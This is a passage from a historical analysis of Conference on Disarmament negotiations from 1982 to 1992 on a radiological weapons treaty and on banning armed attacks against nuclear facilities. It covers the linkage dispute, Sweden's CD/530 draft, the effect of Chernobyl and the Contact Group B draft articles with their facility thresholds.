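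An accidental hit, on the other hand, depends mainly on how close the fighting is and whether there are military targets near the plant. When licensing a plant, some countries already required a safe distance between it and military targets. They calculated the distance from the weapons an enemy would probably use, how widely those weapons might scatter and how strong the plant was.

West Germany wanted to extend this idea internationally, and said that only protective zones could fully protect nuclear installations. Each zone might have an inner circle free of all military targets and an outer circle free of certain types, such as hardened ones. Governments would exchange lists of the zones when they joined the treaty, and mark the installations so that enemy forces fighting nearby could recognise them from the air and the ground and take care.

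But West Germany doubted that governments could establish such zones in the near future. If the size of each zone depended on the strength of its plant, zones would vary between countries and even within one country. If all zones were the same size, they would have to be large enough for the weakest plants. Countries with many plants would also have to give up a substantial part of their territory to what were effectively military sanctuaries. For example, twenty sites, each with a zone extending twenty kilometres around it, would take up 25,000 square kilometres, a tenth of West Germany.

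It therefore fell back on a general ban that would improve on Article 56. The ban could include installations other than power stations, forbid certain military activities nearby and require governments to exchange lists of protected sites. This would have done less than zones to prevent accidental hits, which West Germany had just identified as the more likely cause of a release, because an army could obey the ban and still hit a reactor while aiming at a nearby bridge. The lists and markings would have helped only if the pilot knew where the plant was and the weapon landed where he aimed it.

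### Banning a weapon and banning an act

West Germany also argued that a ban on attacks belonged in a separate agreement because it had a different subject. A radiological weapons treaty dealt with devices made to cause harm by radiation, whereas a power station became a weapon only when an enemy destroyed it. The radioactive release would be a "multiplicator effect", comparable to the flood after an army breaks a dam with ordinary bombs. The two subjects had only the military use of ionising radiation in common. Japan also distinguished between banning a weapon and banning an act, but proposed a closer connection between the two texts.

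This distinction has merit. Governments can comply with a ban on possessing a weapon in peacetime by not making it, and inspectors may be able to check this. A ban on attacks restricts governments only when they use force, so there is nothing to count or destroy beforehand. Inspectors would instead have to examine the facilities that the ban protects, for example to confirm that they are peaceful. The benefits also differ, because a ban on attacks mainly helps countries with nuclear facilities and their neighbours, while limiting the choices of anyone who might fight them.

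Even so, the distinction does not show that the two bans need separate treaties. As Lidgard had pointed out, paragraph III of the joint proposal banned an act. The two sponsors had also negotiated a ban on an act before, in the Conference's predecessor. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, which grew out of identical American and Soviet drafts, prohibits the hostile use of techniques that alter natural processes if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. It does not require states to destroy any equipment. The joint proposal's complaints procedure closely resembled the convention's.

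The comparison with dams also has weaknesses. Article 56 deals with dams and reactors together because destroying either one releases a danger that the victim has stored up. But the UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction mentions radioactive material and not water, and radioactive contamination can last decades longer than a flood. By accepting that an enemy could use a reactor as a weapon, West Germany conceded much of Sweden's argument that a treaty on radiological weapons should deal with such use.

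More importantly, the two bans differ in what governments would have to give up. No army wanted a radiological weapon, so governments could ban it absolutely and lose nothing. Some governments did want the option of bombing an enemy's reactor, whether to cut off electricity or, as at Osirak, to stop a weapons programme, and they would have wanted it even if the drafters had put both bans in one document. Exceptions for military necessity, arguments over self-defence and disputes about which facilities to include all follow from this. They are good reasons to draft the two sets of rules separately, but they leave open whether governments should have to accept both at the same time.

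### One treaty, two treaties or a protocol

Horibe reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies wanted to conclude the radiological weapons treaty quickly and strongly preferred to deal with attacks on nuclear facilities in a separate document. The United States had not yet decided whether it wanted any new rule on attacks, but it did not object to discussing the question within the framework of Additional Protocol I. Sweden and most of the Group of 21 feared that if the treaty went ahead alone, the superpowers would lose interest in a ban on attacks.

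West Germany, Japan and Sweden each offered a compromise in 1982. West Germany proposed an article in the radiological weapons treaty that would commit its parties to start negotiations on protecting nuclear installations as soon as possible. The sponsors would have got their treaty immediately, and Sweden would have got a written promise of negotiations.

There was a precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whose parties promised to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement on chemical weapons. They were still negotiating in Geneva in 1982 and finished only in 1992. The chemical weapons talks had broad support, whereas several delegations questioned whether the Conference should discuss attacks on nuclear facilities at all. Those delegations could have kept a promise to negotiate without ever accepting a ban, and Sweden would have given up its leverage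 in return for talks.

Japan suggested a closer link in a paper dated 1 September, proposing to put the ban on attacks in an optional protocol to the radiological weapons treaty. Horibe, who gives a full account of the proposal, explains that Japan thought both subjects were important and shared the purpose of limiting harm from the spread of radioactive material. But it thought one treaty could not easily ban both a weapon and an act, and it recognised that a ban on attacks had complicated implications for national security and raised many difficult legal and technical questions.

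An optional protocol would have let a government accept a ban on radiological weapons without giving up the right to attack nuclear facilities. Governments that wanted both bans could have accepted both without waiting for a new negotiation. But the protocol would have bound only the governments that joined it. A state that expected to bomb a neighbour's reactor could have stayed out, and the neighbour would have gained nothing by joining. The Conference would still have needed consensus on the text, so a government with no intention of joining could have blocked it.

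Japan did not insist on this structure. On 3 September, it stated in a correction, *Prohibition of Attacks Against Nuclear Facilities* (1982), that it had no intention of excluding "an independent and separate treaty". If its own proposal failed, Japan's position would therefore be close to West Germany's.

Japan had strong domestic reasons to look for a solution. Horibe counts 26 nuclear power stations, six fuel processing facilities and a reprocessing plant in the country at the time. The attack on Osirak shocked the government. On 9 June 1982, Prime Minister Zenko Suzuki told the General Assembly's second special session on disarmament that it was essential to ensure the security of peaceful nuclear facilities, and he promised that Japan would contribute actively to international efforts. The foreign ministry also commissioned the Japan Institute of International Affairs to study the effects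 of attacks on reactors, and the institute completed the study by February 1984.

Sweden moved some way towards the others. Zaleski reports that in 1982 it proposed a draft treaty with two separate protocols, one on radiological weapons as such and the other on attacks against nuclear facilities. This met the objection that the two subjects needed different rules, while keeping them in the same treaty. The structure had a recent model in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governments had adopted in Geneva in October 1980. That convention consists of a general treaty and separate protocols on particular weapons, and a state had to accept at least two of the three original protocols to join.

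The effect of the Swedish draft would have depended on a similar rule about acceptance. If every party had to accept both protocols, the draft would have been a single treaty in two parts, and the superpowers would have had the same objections as before. If a state could accept only one, the draft would have been close to Japan's proposal. Separate drafting was fairly easy for everyone to accept, but the interests of Sweden and the superpowers conflicted over whether a government could have the weapons ban without the attack ban.

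The second special session had taken no action on radiological weapons, so Wegener sought common ground by sending delegations a letter and a questionnaire about the relationship between the two subjects. According to the Committee on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on Radiological Weapons* (1982), this issue had earlier threatened to deadlock the talks. When the group met again on 2 September, some delegations were more flexible about how to organise the work, but they could not resolve the dispute. Several members suggested using Wegener's compilation of treaty provisions as the basis for further talks on traditional radiological weapons, and some wanted simultaneous negotiations on attacks. The group could agree only to recommend that the Conference set up a working group again in 1983.

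At the General Assembly that autumn, Sweden, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet ally Hungary sponsored a resolution on radiological weapons. The UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1982) lists Bangladesh, Colombia and Costa Rica as later sponsors. Horibe notes that the draft included a request for the Conference to keep looking for a solution to the question of banning attacks on civilian nuclear facilities. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 13 December as resolution 37/99 C, *Prohibition of the development, production, stockpiling and use of radiological weapons* (1982). Zaleski points out that the resolution followed the working group's two-track approach, so governments with opposite views on linkage could support it.

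The UN General Assembly dealt with Osirak in another resolution the same year, *Resolution 37/18*. It called for further consideration of legal measures against armed attacks on nuclear facilities, and threats of such attacks, to contribute to the safe development of peaceful nuclear energy. It also asked the Secretary-General to have experts study the consequences of the Israeli strike. That request put the protection of peaceful programmes on the UN's agenda alongside Sweden's concern with radioactive releases, without choosing between them.

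## Two working groups and Sweden's single text, 1983 to 1986

Members of the Conference began 1983 without agreement on linkage, so they agreed to leave the question aside until the end of the session. On 29 March they made Lidgard, the Swedish ambassador, chairman of the working group on radiological weapons. On 8 April the group accepted his suggestion to divide in two. Group A, coordinated by the United States, took "traditional" radiological weapons, and Group B, coordinated by the Soviet Union, took attacks on nuclear facilities. The annual report of the Committee on Disarmament (1983) describes the work of both groups.

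One delegation did not oppose setting up Group B but refused to take part in it. Neither the annual report nor Horibe names the state. The Soviet Union can be ruled out because it ran the group, and Britain probably can be too because it submitted a paper on attacks in June, but most of the forty members remain possible. Staying away allowed the delegation to say later that it had never negotiated on the subject, without being blamed for blocking everyone else.

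Group A held twelve meetings under Morris Busby, an American diplomat. It had to settle disputes over the definition of the weapon, peaceful uses of radioactive material, commitments on nuclear disarmament, and compliance. On 3 August Busby circulated a complete draft treaty with the disputed passages in square brackets. The brackets enclosed the whole article on peaceful uses, the article on nuclear disarmament, and the paragraph that exempted nuclear explosives. The group agreed only that he could forward the draft on his own responsibility.

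The weapons treaty was still not ready after a session in which Group A did not have to discuss attacks. Some members may have held back, waiting to see what Group B produced. But the disputes over nuclear disarmament and peaceful uses were older than the dispute over linkage, and would have remained even if Sweden had withdrawn its proposal.

### Five possible aims

Most members of Group B agreed that attacks on nuclear facilities could cause mass destruction and that governments needed effective legal measures against them. They could not agree on what the measures were for. The annual report lists five candidate aims:

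- to avoid effects like those of weapons of mass destruction;
- to strengthen the existing legal protection of nuclear facilities;
- to ban attacks because they amount to using a radiological weapon, or at least to waging radiological warfare;
- to ensure the safe development of nuclear energy;
- to combine some of these.

Each aim implied a different treaty. A government that wanted to avoid mass destruction would consider only how much radioactivity a site held. One that wanted to strengthen existing law would start from the gaps in Article 56, such as its omission of reprocessing plants, though some delegations doubted that the gaps were serious enough to need filling. The third aim, Sweden's own, tied the ban to the radiological weapons treaty.

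The fourth aim came from the Soviet Union's allies, who had submitted a paper in February on the safe development of nuclear energy. This aim could justify protecting a site that held no radioactivity, because bombing an unfuelled reactor also sets back a country's nuclear programme. Horibe connects it with the right to peaceful nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and thinks states outside that treaty would have found it hard to accept as the purpose of a new treaty.

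### Five lists of facilities

Members also suggested five scopes for the ban. It could protect all nuclear facilities, all those in developing countries without nuclear weapons, civilian facilities only, civilian facilities above a threshold of power or radioactivity, or facilities under IAEA safeguards. They generally understood that none of these scopes covered submarines, other naval vessels, spacecraft or any nuclear-powered device designed as a weapons system.

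The table applies the five scopes to some sites of the time. The N Reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, made plutonium for American weapons and supplied steam to generate civilian electricity.

| Site | All facilities | Developing states without nuclear weapons | Civilian only | Civilian above a threshold | Under safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barsebäck power station, Sweden | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
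| Osirak before the 1981 strike, Iraq | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the threshold | Yes |
| Pakistan's enrichment plant | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| A small university reactor, West Germany | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| N Reactor, United States | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |

Only the first scope would have protected every site, including part of the American weapons programme. The second would have left out Barsebäck, although a million people lived in its danger zone. The fourth matched protection to danger most closely, but its coverage of Osirak depended on whether the drafters measured the power the reactor was built for or the radioactive material it held.

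Some delegations argued that all facilities in states without nuclear weapons were civilian and deserved protection. This was more a legal presumption than a fact. India had made its 1974 nuclear explosive with plutonium from a research reactor, and it still counted as a state without nuclear weapons. Other delegations concluded from such cases that the ban should cover all plants, since nobody could reliably separate military from civilian ones.

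Supporters proposed protecting at least the facilities under IAEA safeguards, since this test already existed. Opponents replied that the test was insufficient because safeguards coverage was still uneven and the nuclear powers could choose which of their sites, if any, to place under safeguards.

One delegation suggested using "generic danger", meaning the danger typical of a type of facility. The drafters could then judge spent fuel stores or reactors as classes, without assessing each site. They could also use the concept to decide when protection should begin and end. A reactor might gain protection when it first started up and lose it after the operator had removed the fuel and closed the plant. Under that rule, Osirak would have had no protection in June 1981 because it had not yet started up.

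The choice of scope also determined how much inspection the treaty needed. Some delegations argued that the treaty would ban attacks, so inspectors had no reason to examine the potential victim, and others added that it would be enough to establish that an attack had occurred. The delegations that called this argument "somewhat over-simplified" had a point. It would work if the treaty protected every facility, because a bombed reactor is hard to hide. But if the treaty protected only civilian or safeguarded plants, an attacker could claim that the site had been making weapons, and someone would have to check.

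Group B had no more success with protective zones, the idea in West Germany's 1982 paper. Members doubted that one radius could suit plants that differed so much in design, contents and location, and some worried that governments would hide military activity inside the zones. One suggestion was to make an attacker absolutely liable, meaning it would owe compensation regardless of fault, if severe radiological consequences followed. This would have covered the accidental hits that West Germany thought most likely, but the victim would have had to collect the money from a state that might have won the war.

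Another question was whether the Environmental Modification Convention already covered attacks on nuclear facilities. A large radioactive release could certainly be severe enough to qualify, but bombing a building is hard to describe as manipulating a natural process.

### The mass destruction criterion

Many delegations wanted to ban only attacks that could cause mass destruction. Besides their technical argument, they made a procedural one, that this limit followed from the working group's mandate, since the Conference was discussing radiological weapons under an agenda item on new weapons of mass destruction. An attack on a reactor was a matter for the Conference if it could have effects on that scale. But if the ban also covered laboratories and fuel factories, opponents could more easily say that the question should be dealt with under the laws of war.

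The criterion also kept the list short. Governments that might want to bomb an enemy's nuclear sites would have to give up only the targets most dangerous to everyone. Experts could also express the limit in megawatts and becquerels.

Some delegations, which the annual report does not name, opposed it. They said that equating an attack with the use of a radiological weapon, or relying on "mass destruction" at all, was unlikely to be fruitful. They preferred to settle the main purpose of any further ban, work out practical limits to its scope, and then see how far existing law already met the need. Other delegations took this as an attempt to thwart the negotiations and answered that avoiding mass destruction was the very basis of the group's work.

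The second set of opponents wanted more protection, especially for the small research reactors of developing countries. Members had already argued about this in 1982, and Group B did not resolve it.

Horibe identifies several difficulties with the criterion. Nobody had defined how many deaths, or how much contaminated land, amounted to mass destruction. Governments would ask whether they could freely attack facilities below the line. They would also ask whether they could attack a facility above it in a way that released little radioactive material, for instance by bombing a power station's turbines and leaving the reactor alone.

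The last question is the hardest, because the criterion can apply to either facilities or attacks. If it applies to facilities, any attack on a large reactor is a breach, which gives commanders a simple rule. If it applies to attacks, the reactor remains a lawful target for anyone confident of not causing a release. Commanders would then have to forecast the damage, much as they do under Article 56, which Sweden had criticised for leaving too much to the attacker.

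Horibe thinks the practical approach, which starts with the purpose and limits of a further ban, would still be useful today. It does not require agreement on a theory of mass destruction first. But in 1983 it would have led to the same dispute, since governments could not have identified the "practical limits" without saying which attacks they wanted to remain free to make.

### Linkage returns

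The working group took up linkage on 11 and 15 August. The secretariat had compiled a list of six possible arrangements, and delegations suggested two more. Five of the eight were familiar from the previous year: a single treaty, one treaty with two protocols, a weapons treaty with one protocol on attacks, a weapons treaty with a promise to negotiate on attacks, and two treaties with no connection. The others were new:

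- Members could write two treaties and agree that neither would be concluded until the other was ready.
- They could conclude the weapons treaty with an understanding that governments would amend existing law, in particular Additional Protocol I, to cover attacks fully.
- They could add a clause to the weapons treaty under which the parties would merely consider the question of attacks further.

The first would have met the objection that a weapon and an act needed different rules. But a deadlock over attacks would still have held up the weapons treaty, so this option preserved Sweden's leverage and offered the superpowers nothing. The second would have moved the question to a different forum and would not have bound the United States, which had not joined the Protocol.

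Delegations remained "considerably far apart". They recommended setting up a working group again in 1984 to review how best to make progress.

Outside pressure was growing slightly. According to the IAEA's *Protection of Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes Against Armed Attacks* (1984), the agency's member states asked its Director General in October 1983 to keep them informed of progress towards binding rules against such attacks. In December the General Assembly asked the Conference to continue its search for "a prompt solution", whereas the year before it had asked only for a solution.

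At the start of the 1984 session, the Conference set up the group again, now calling it an ad hoc committee, but did not divide it into separate groups. Horibe explains that members still disagreed about the procedure for resolving linkage. Separate groups tended to produce separate texts, so dividing the work could look like a step towards two treaties.

### Sweden's single text

Sweden then tried to end the argument by drafting parts of the treaty. UN records date its working paper, *Proposals for parts of a treaty prohibiting radiological weapons* (1984), to 3 August 1984, while Zaleski gives 18 June. Delegations may have seen an earlier version, since Zaleski says the committee had focused on the paper, and the committee finished its report on 10 August. The paper is usually known by its document number, CD/530, and the Conference on Disarmament (1984) printed it in full with its annual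 report.

Sweden wrote that the discussions since 1980 had deepened understanding but had also made some problems "ever more intricate", and that it was time to return to simple formulas. Sweden based its text on Busby's draft and changed only the parts where it thought progress had been too slow.

The main change was in Article I. Busby's draft began with radiological weapons and added a ban on deliberately spreading other radioactive material. Under the first paragraph of Sweden's text, parties would never release or disseminate radioactive material for hostile purposes, causing destruction, damage or injury by radiation, whether by "using radiological weapons" or by "attacking nuclear facilities". A second paragraph banned developing, producing, stockpiling or possessing the weapons. This put the use of the weapons and attacks on facilities under the same rule, so there was no separate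 ban on attacks for opponents to remove.

Article II defined the protected facilities. They had to be on land and belong to one of four types:

- reactors designed for a thermal output that could exceed 10 megawatts;
- intermediate stores designed for more than 10¹⁸ becquerels of spent fuel;
- reprocessing plants of any size;
- waste deposits containing more than 10¹⁸ becquerels.

Sweden justified the thresholds by the need to prevent mass destruction, but set them low. About four tonnes of reactor fuel would reach 10¹⁸ becquerels at the activity Lidgard had given for fuel a month after removal, and a large reactor holds more than a hundred tonnes. A 10-megawatt reactor has about a three-hundredth of the thermal output of the power station in his 1981 speech. On the crude assumption that the lethal area shrinks in proportion, it would fall from 100 square kilometres to about a third of one.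 A release on that scale could kill many people in a city, but it would be far less destructive than a nuclear explosion. The 10-megawatt threshold brought in the larger research reactors, which mattered to the Group of 21.

A facility also had to be on a register kept by the treaty's depositary. A government would apply by giving the plant's exact location, its type and its capacity in megawatts or becquerels. The depositary would then arrange for one or more experts to visit the site and check whether it met the definition. If it did, the depositary would enter it in the register and notify all the parties. Protection was therefore voluntary, and to get it a government had to tell its potential enemies where the plant was and let inspectors in.

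The inspectors would check the type and size of the plant but not its purpose. This let Sweden avoid the argument over which plants were peaceful. The word "civilian" does not appear in the definition, although in 1982 Sweden had thought the treaty would have to leave out military facilities. A nuclear power could in theory have registered a reactor that made plutonium for bombs, if it was willing to admit outside experts. India or Pakistan could have registered a large unsafeguarded reactor without accepting safeguards on it.

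The article on attacks was narrower than the register suggested, because it banned only attacks that released radioactive material. Osirak, designed for about 40 megawatts, could have been registered before it received any fuel, but Israel could still have bombed it without violating Article I. Registration also would not have protected an unfinished power station such as Bushehr in Iran, which Horibe notes Iraq attacked between 1984 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War.

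Sweden's wording may also have left a small gap. Busby's draft banned spreading any radioactive material to cause harm, even if nobody had prepared it as a weapon. Sweden dropped that paragraph and relied on the general ban in its Article I, but the words "neither ... nor" could mean that the ban covered only two methods. Someone who scattered untreated reactor waste without attacking a facility might argue that the waste was not a radiological weapon and that the ban therefore did not apply.

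Other changes required concessions from the Group of 21. Sweden removed the duty to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, but kept a promise to help develop protection against radiation. It also removed the separate article on nuclear disarmament and kept the exemption for nuclear explosives. In return, it added a statement that nothing in the treaty legitimised the use of nuclear weapons. The statement partly answered Brazil's 1981 complaint but did not commit the nuclear powers to any negotiation.

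The Group of 21 and many other members nevertheless supported the paper because, according to Horibe, they thought it provided the best framework for making progress. This support did not amount to endorsing every article, but it made Sweden's text the centre of the committee's work in 1984 and 1985.

### The American and British objections

Horibe reports that the United States opposed joining the two subjects in one treaty but held that the Conference should continue to raise the question of attacks, whatever Washington finally decided about it. Britain considered a single instrument neither practical nor desirable. The United States responded to CD/530 that it essentially merged the two subjects again, reviving the problems of linkage without solving them, and had limited value. According to Zaleski, opponents also argued that trying to settle both subjects in one treaty could lead to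 stalemate on both.

Horibe cites American government reports and a disarmament periodical for these positions, and these sources give the conclusions more fully than the reasoning. The fear of stalemate was reasonable, because Group B had not agreed on an aim or a list of facilities, and a treaty that depended on both would have to wait for them. But the argument assumed that the weapons treaty could progress alone, and Group A's results in 1983 gave little support for that.

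A single treaty was also a problem for governments, including the United States, that had not decided whether they wanted a new rule on attacks. Two treaties would have let the United States ban radiological weapons, which nobody had, and put off the decision on attacks indefinitely. Under Sweden's text, it would have to accept limits on its choice of targets or vote against a ban on radiological weapons that it had proposed itself. Sweden designed the text to force that choice, but the United States could avoid it by withholding agreement in Geneva, where decisions required consensus.

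The committee reached no consensus in 1984. As quoted by the IAEA, the committee acknowledged that it had not fulfilled its mandate and recommended continuing its work in 1985.

### The Soviet change and the three contact groups

Until 1985 the Soviet Union and its allies had also opposed a single treaty. Horibe reports that in June of that year they became willing to deal with both subjects in one agreement and said they could accept either option. Horibe does not explain why. Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader three months earlier, but the timing alone does not show that he was the reason.

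After the change, one of the joint proposal's two sponsors was no longer part of the opposition. This did not bring agreement much closer, because a single objector could block consensus, and a government that would accept either option had little reason to press the Americans for one of them.

The committee continued to discuss CD/530 in 1985, along with treaty elements that its chairman suggested. He compiled the results under four headings: scope, definitions, peaceful uses, and the nuclear arms race and disarmament. That November, Australia, Czechoslovakia and Sweden jointly submitted a text on radiological weapons to the General Assembly, *Draft resolution* (1985). The sponsors were a Western state, a Soviet ally and a neutral state, but this did not signal a breakthrough, since members of the same three camps had sponsored the 1982 resolution while disagreeing about linkage.

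According to Zaleski, the committee set up three contact groups in 1986, one on scope and definitions, one on peaceful uses and nuclear disarmament, and one on verification and compliance. Each group dealt with weapons and attacks together, which suited Sweden's approach. But the first group still had to decide whether the scope included attacks.

### What Chernobyl changed

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later, monitors at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected the radioactivity, which alerted the outside world. The explosion was an accident during a test, but it showed what could happen when a reactor core was exposed to the air.

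The destroyed reactor had an electrical output of 1,000 megawatts, the same as Lidgard's 1981 example. He had predicted that an area of the order of 1,000 square kilometres would remain empty for a long time. The Soviet authorities cleared the area within 30 kilometres, about 2,800 square kilometres, and moved some 116,000 people that year. By later estimates, about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ becquerels escaped, fourteen times the amount that would have qualified a spent fuel store for Sweden's register.

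The accident matched his estimate of deaths less closely. He had expected lethal exposure across about 100 square kilometres, but acute radiation sickness killed 28 people in the following months, all of them plant staff or emergency workers. The heat of the fire carried much of the material high into the air, and the authorities evacuated the nearest town within about two days. Evacuation might be impossible in wartime, so the accident does not disprove his figure, but it does suggest that long-term contamination is the more certain result.

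Chernobyl also drew attention to a difference that Burrus Carnahan later pointed out, that Western reactors had strong containments while many Soviet and East European reactors did not. Horibe infers that Western states would have found it hard to accept a ban that depended on the amount of radiation harm.

CD/530 put reactors on the register by thermal output, so it treated Western and Soviet power stations alike. But it banned attacks only if they released radioactive material, which would have given reactors with strong containment buildings less legal protection. A NATO attack on an uncontained reactor in Eastern Europe would almost certainly have broken the treaty, while a Soviet attack with the same bomb on a contained reactor in West Germany might have disabled it without causing a release, and so without a breach.

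The contrast between East and West had exceptions, since newer Soviet reactors had containments and Britain's gas-cooled reactors had no separate containment building. Containment is also least reliable when an attack damages both it and the cooling system. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half the core melted in 1979, the containment was intact and kept in almost all the radioactivity. West Germany's experts had warned that a strike could both damage the containment and cause a meltdown.

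A drafter could have removed the imbalance by forbidding any attack on a registered reactor, regardless of how much radioactive material the attack released. The mass destruction criterion would then have determined only which facilities were listed, and commanders would not have had to apply it. Governments would also have had to give up more targets, including the turbines and transformers of power stations.

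Chernobyl strengthened the case for some kind of ban, but Horibe's account of 1986 includes no example of a government changing its position on linkage because of it. The three contact groups did not produce an agreed text. The Conference recommended that members consider, at the start of the 1987 session, how best to make further progress, and in 1987 members went back to separate groups for weapons and attacks.

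## The draft articles on attacks, 1987 to 1992

The Conference re-established its committee on radiological weapons in February 1987, and the committee spent five meetings discussing how to proceed. On 19 June it went back to the two groups of 1983, which it now called contact groups. Sadaaki Numata of Japan coordinated Group A, on radiological weapons as such, and Hadi Wayarabi of Indonesia coordinated Group B, on attacks. The committee used the same arrangement every year through 1992. In 1991 and 1992 one delegation, which the annual reports do not name, took no part in Group B.

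### A record that bound nobody

Group B produced a document called the coordinator's record, in which the coordinator wrote a draft clause for each subject, listed any rival versions as "alternatives", and put objections in footnotes. The record was not binding on any delegation. The group attached it to the committee's annual report and resumed work from it the following year.

Governments could work on wording before they had settled linkage. A footnote on the first page reserved every delegation's position on linkage and on whether nuclear facilities needed any more legal protection. The second reservation mattered to the United States, which said in a 1989 statement quoted by Horibe that it had not concluded that such attacks should be subject to additional legal measures.

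The drawback was that delegations did not have to compromise. A delegation that disliked a clause could propose an alternative, and under the consensus rule the others could hardly remove it. According to the Conference on Disarmament's report for 1987, the first record contained four versions of the main promise, four definitions of a nuclear facility and five sets of criteria for protection. The group had no time that year to draft anything on verification.

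The text then became shorter. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of Contact Group B* ran to thirteen pages in 1988 and eight in 1989. The 1990 report had three versions of the main promise, two definitions and one set of criteria. Some of this was real progress, but some was tidying. Two of the four promises in the 1987 record had meant nearly the same thing, and the demand that protected facilities be peaceful and under safeguards had moved from the criteria to a footnote.

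The group amended the record at eight meetings in 1991, under Guéorgui Dimitrov of Bulgaria, and at five in 1992, under John Ausman of Canada. The final version is in the annual report of the Conference on Disarmament (1992). Most of its clauses are the same as in 1990.

### Three versions of the main promise

The record offered three versions of what governments would undertake:

- The listed-facilities clause: parties would never attack "nuclear facilities covered by this Treaty".
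- The all-facilities clause: parties would never attack, or threaten to attack, any nuclear facility.
- The release clause: parties would never release and disseminate radioactive substances by attacking facilities covered by the treaty.

All three versions contained the words "never under any circumstances" and would have applied even in lawful self-defence. Unlike Article 56, none had an exception for a power station that supplied an army.

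The release clause took the same approach as Sweden's 1984 text. It too left a loophole for attacks that released no radioactive material and put reactors with strong containments at a disadvantage. The listed-facilities clause removed both problems by forbidding any attack on a protected site, even if it released none.

Only the all-facilities clause mentioned threats. The idea of banning them was in a footnote in 1987 and part of the text by 1990. Such a ban would have affected governments in peacetime, since a minister who hinted at bombing a neighbour's enrichment plant could have broken the treaty even if no attack followed.

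The IAEA's *Prohibition of All Armed Attacks Against Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes* (1991) describes Group B as trying to avoid mass destruction without creating "undue military advantages". A government gains an advantage from the ban if it can shelter military work inside a protected site, and covering more sites creates more opportunities to do so. The all-facilities clause would have covered the most sites but did nothing to prevent this.

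In 1992 the group concentrated on the scope of the ban and reviewed the three versions one by one. Delegations informally circulated two new versions but withdrew them because neither attracted wide support. The original three were therefore the same at the end as they had been in 1990.

A second promise, which appeared in the record in only one version, was not to assist, encourage or induce anyone "to act in contravention of this Treaty". An ally that refuelled an attacker's bombers or supplied target coordinates could have been in breach. The wording was less clear about help for a state outside the treaty, because a state cannot easily contravene a treaty it has not joined.

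### What counted as an attack

The record defined an attack as "any act by a State" that caused one of three results, directly or indirectly, or that the state designed to cause one:

- damage to a nuclear facility, or its destruction;
- interference with its operation, including any interruption, stoppage or breakdown;
- injury to its staff, or their death.

This definition did not require any use of force. Read literally, it covered sabotage, a computer virus that stopped a plant, and a blockade that kept out its fuel. It even covered a government closing one of its own reactors, because the facility did not have to belong to another state. The drafters surely did not intend that, and a few words would have corrected it.

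An attack did not have to be intentional. A bomb that missed a bridge and hit a reactor would have counted, so the definition covered the accidental hits that West Germany had thought most likely. The 1987 version covered only acts that caused one of the results. By 1990 the definition also covered acts designed to cause them, so a failed raid would have counted too. The words "by a State" had also been added, which excluded attacks by terrorists and rebels.

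In 1981 Lidgard had reassured governments that they could stop a station's power supply by cutting its lines, without hitting the reactor. The listed-facilities clause would have ruled that out because it also covered interference, and a reactor that suddenly loses its connection to the grid has to cut its output sharply or shut down. Such a ban makes sense for safety, because the same lines may supply the cooling pumps. But it would also have prevented armies from cutting off the power from any protected station in wartime, and governments that had hesitated over Sweden's narrower proposal were unlikely to accept that.

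Some delegations had argued in 1987 that the treaty did not need to define an attack, and that this definition clearly belonged with an unlimited ban. Others wanted a definition whichever promise the treaty contained. They had a point, since without one a government could have argued that cutting a cable was not an attack. The release clause would have reduced the effect of the definition, because interference that caused no release would still have been allowed.

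### Which facilities, and how large

The record contained two definitions of a nuclear facility. The register definition listed five types:

- nuclear reactors;
- intermediate stores of spent fuel;
- reprocessing plants;
- waste deposits, including temporary ones;
- installations that produce or use very strong sources of gamma radiation.

A facility of one of these types also had to be on the register. A footnote recorded a suggestion to add plants that process nuclear fuel or enrich uranium.

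The broad definition covered a reactor or "any other facility" that produced, handled, treated, processed or stored nuclear fuel or other nuclear material. This included enrichment plants and small laboratories. Taken literally, it also included a submarine's reactor, a factory making plutonium parts for bombs, and a bunker full of nuclear warheads, since warheads contain nuclear material. One proposal in the 1987 record would have excluded reactors not on land and the military facilities of the nuclear powers. By 1990 that proposal had disappeared, although a footnote still recorded the view that protected facilities should not belong to weapons systems.

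The criteria then set the size a facility had to reach:

| Type of facility | Criterion in 1990 | Alternative figure in 1990 | In 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Designed for a heat output that could exceed 1 megawatt | 10 megawatts | Both figures remained |
| Spent fuel store | Designed to store more than 10¹⁷ Bq | 10¹⁸ Bq | Only 10¹⁷ Bq |
| Reprocessing plant | Designed to contain more than 10¹⁷ Bq | 10¹⁸ Bq | Only 10¹⁷ Bq |
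| Waste deposit | Containing more than 10¹⁷ Bq | 10¹⁸ Bq | Only 10¹⁷ Bq |
| Gamma source installation | Designed for at least 6 × 10¹⁶ Bq × MeV | 10¹⁷ Bq × MeV | Both figures remained |

The draft articles covered only stationary facilities on land. Some delegations wanted to consider facilities such as floating power stations in territorial waters and exclusive economic zones.

To be covered, a reactor also had to have reached first criticality, the point at which its chain reaction first sustains itself, and not have been decommissioned. Sweden's 1984 text had not required criticality. The new condition served the purpose of preventing radioactive releases, but it gave a hostile government a legal reason to strike before start-up, in addition to the practical reason Israel had given in 1981.

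The unit for gamma sources is the number of decays per second multiplied by the gamma energy per decay, so it measures power. The lower figure equals about 10 kilowatts. Cobalt-60 gives off about 2.5 million electronvolts (MeV) of gamma energy per decay, so a plant using it would need roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁶ Bq to qualify. Large commercial plants that sterilise medical supplies can hold that much, while a hospital's cobalt machine for treating cancer holds far less.

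The group's main change in 1992 was to delete the figure of 10¹⁸ Bq, which widened the ban. Spent fuel from a typical power reactor has an activity of very roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁶ Bq per tonne after ten years of storage. A store would therefore need a capacity of about seven tonnes to qualify under the remaining figure of 10¹⁷ Bq, compared with nearly seventy under the deleted one. A large reactor discharged something like thirty tonnes a year, so either figure would soon have covered a power station's store, and the change mattered more for smaller programmes.

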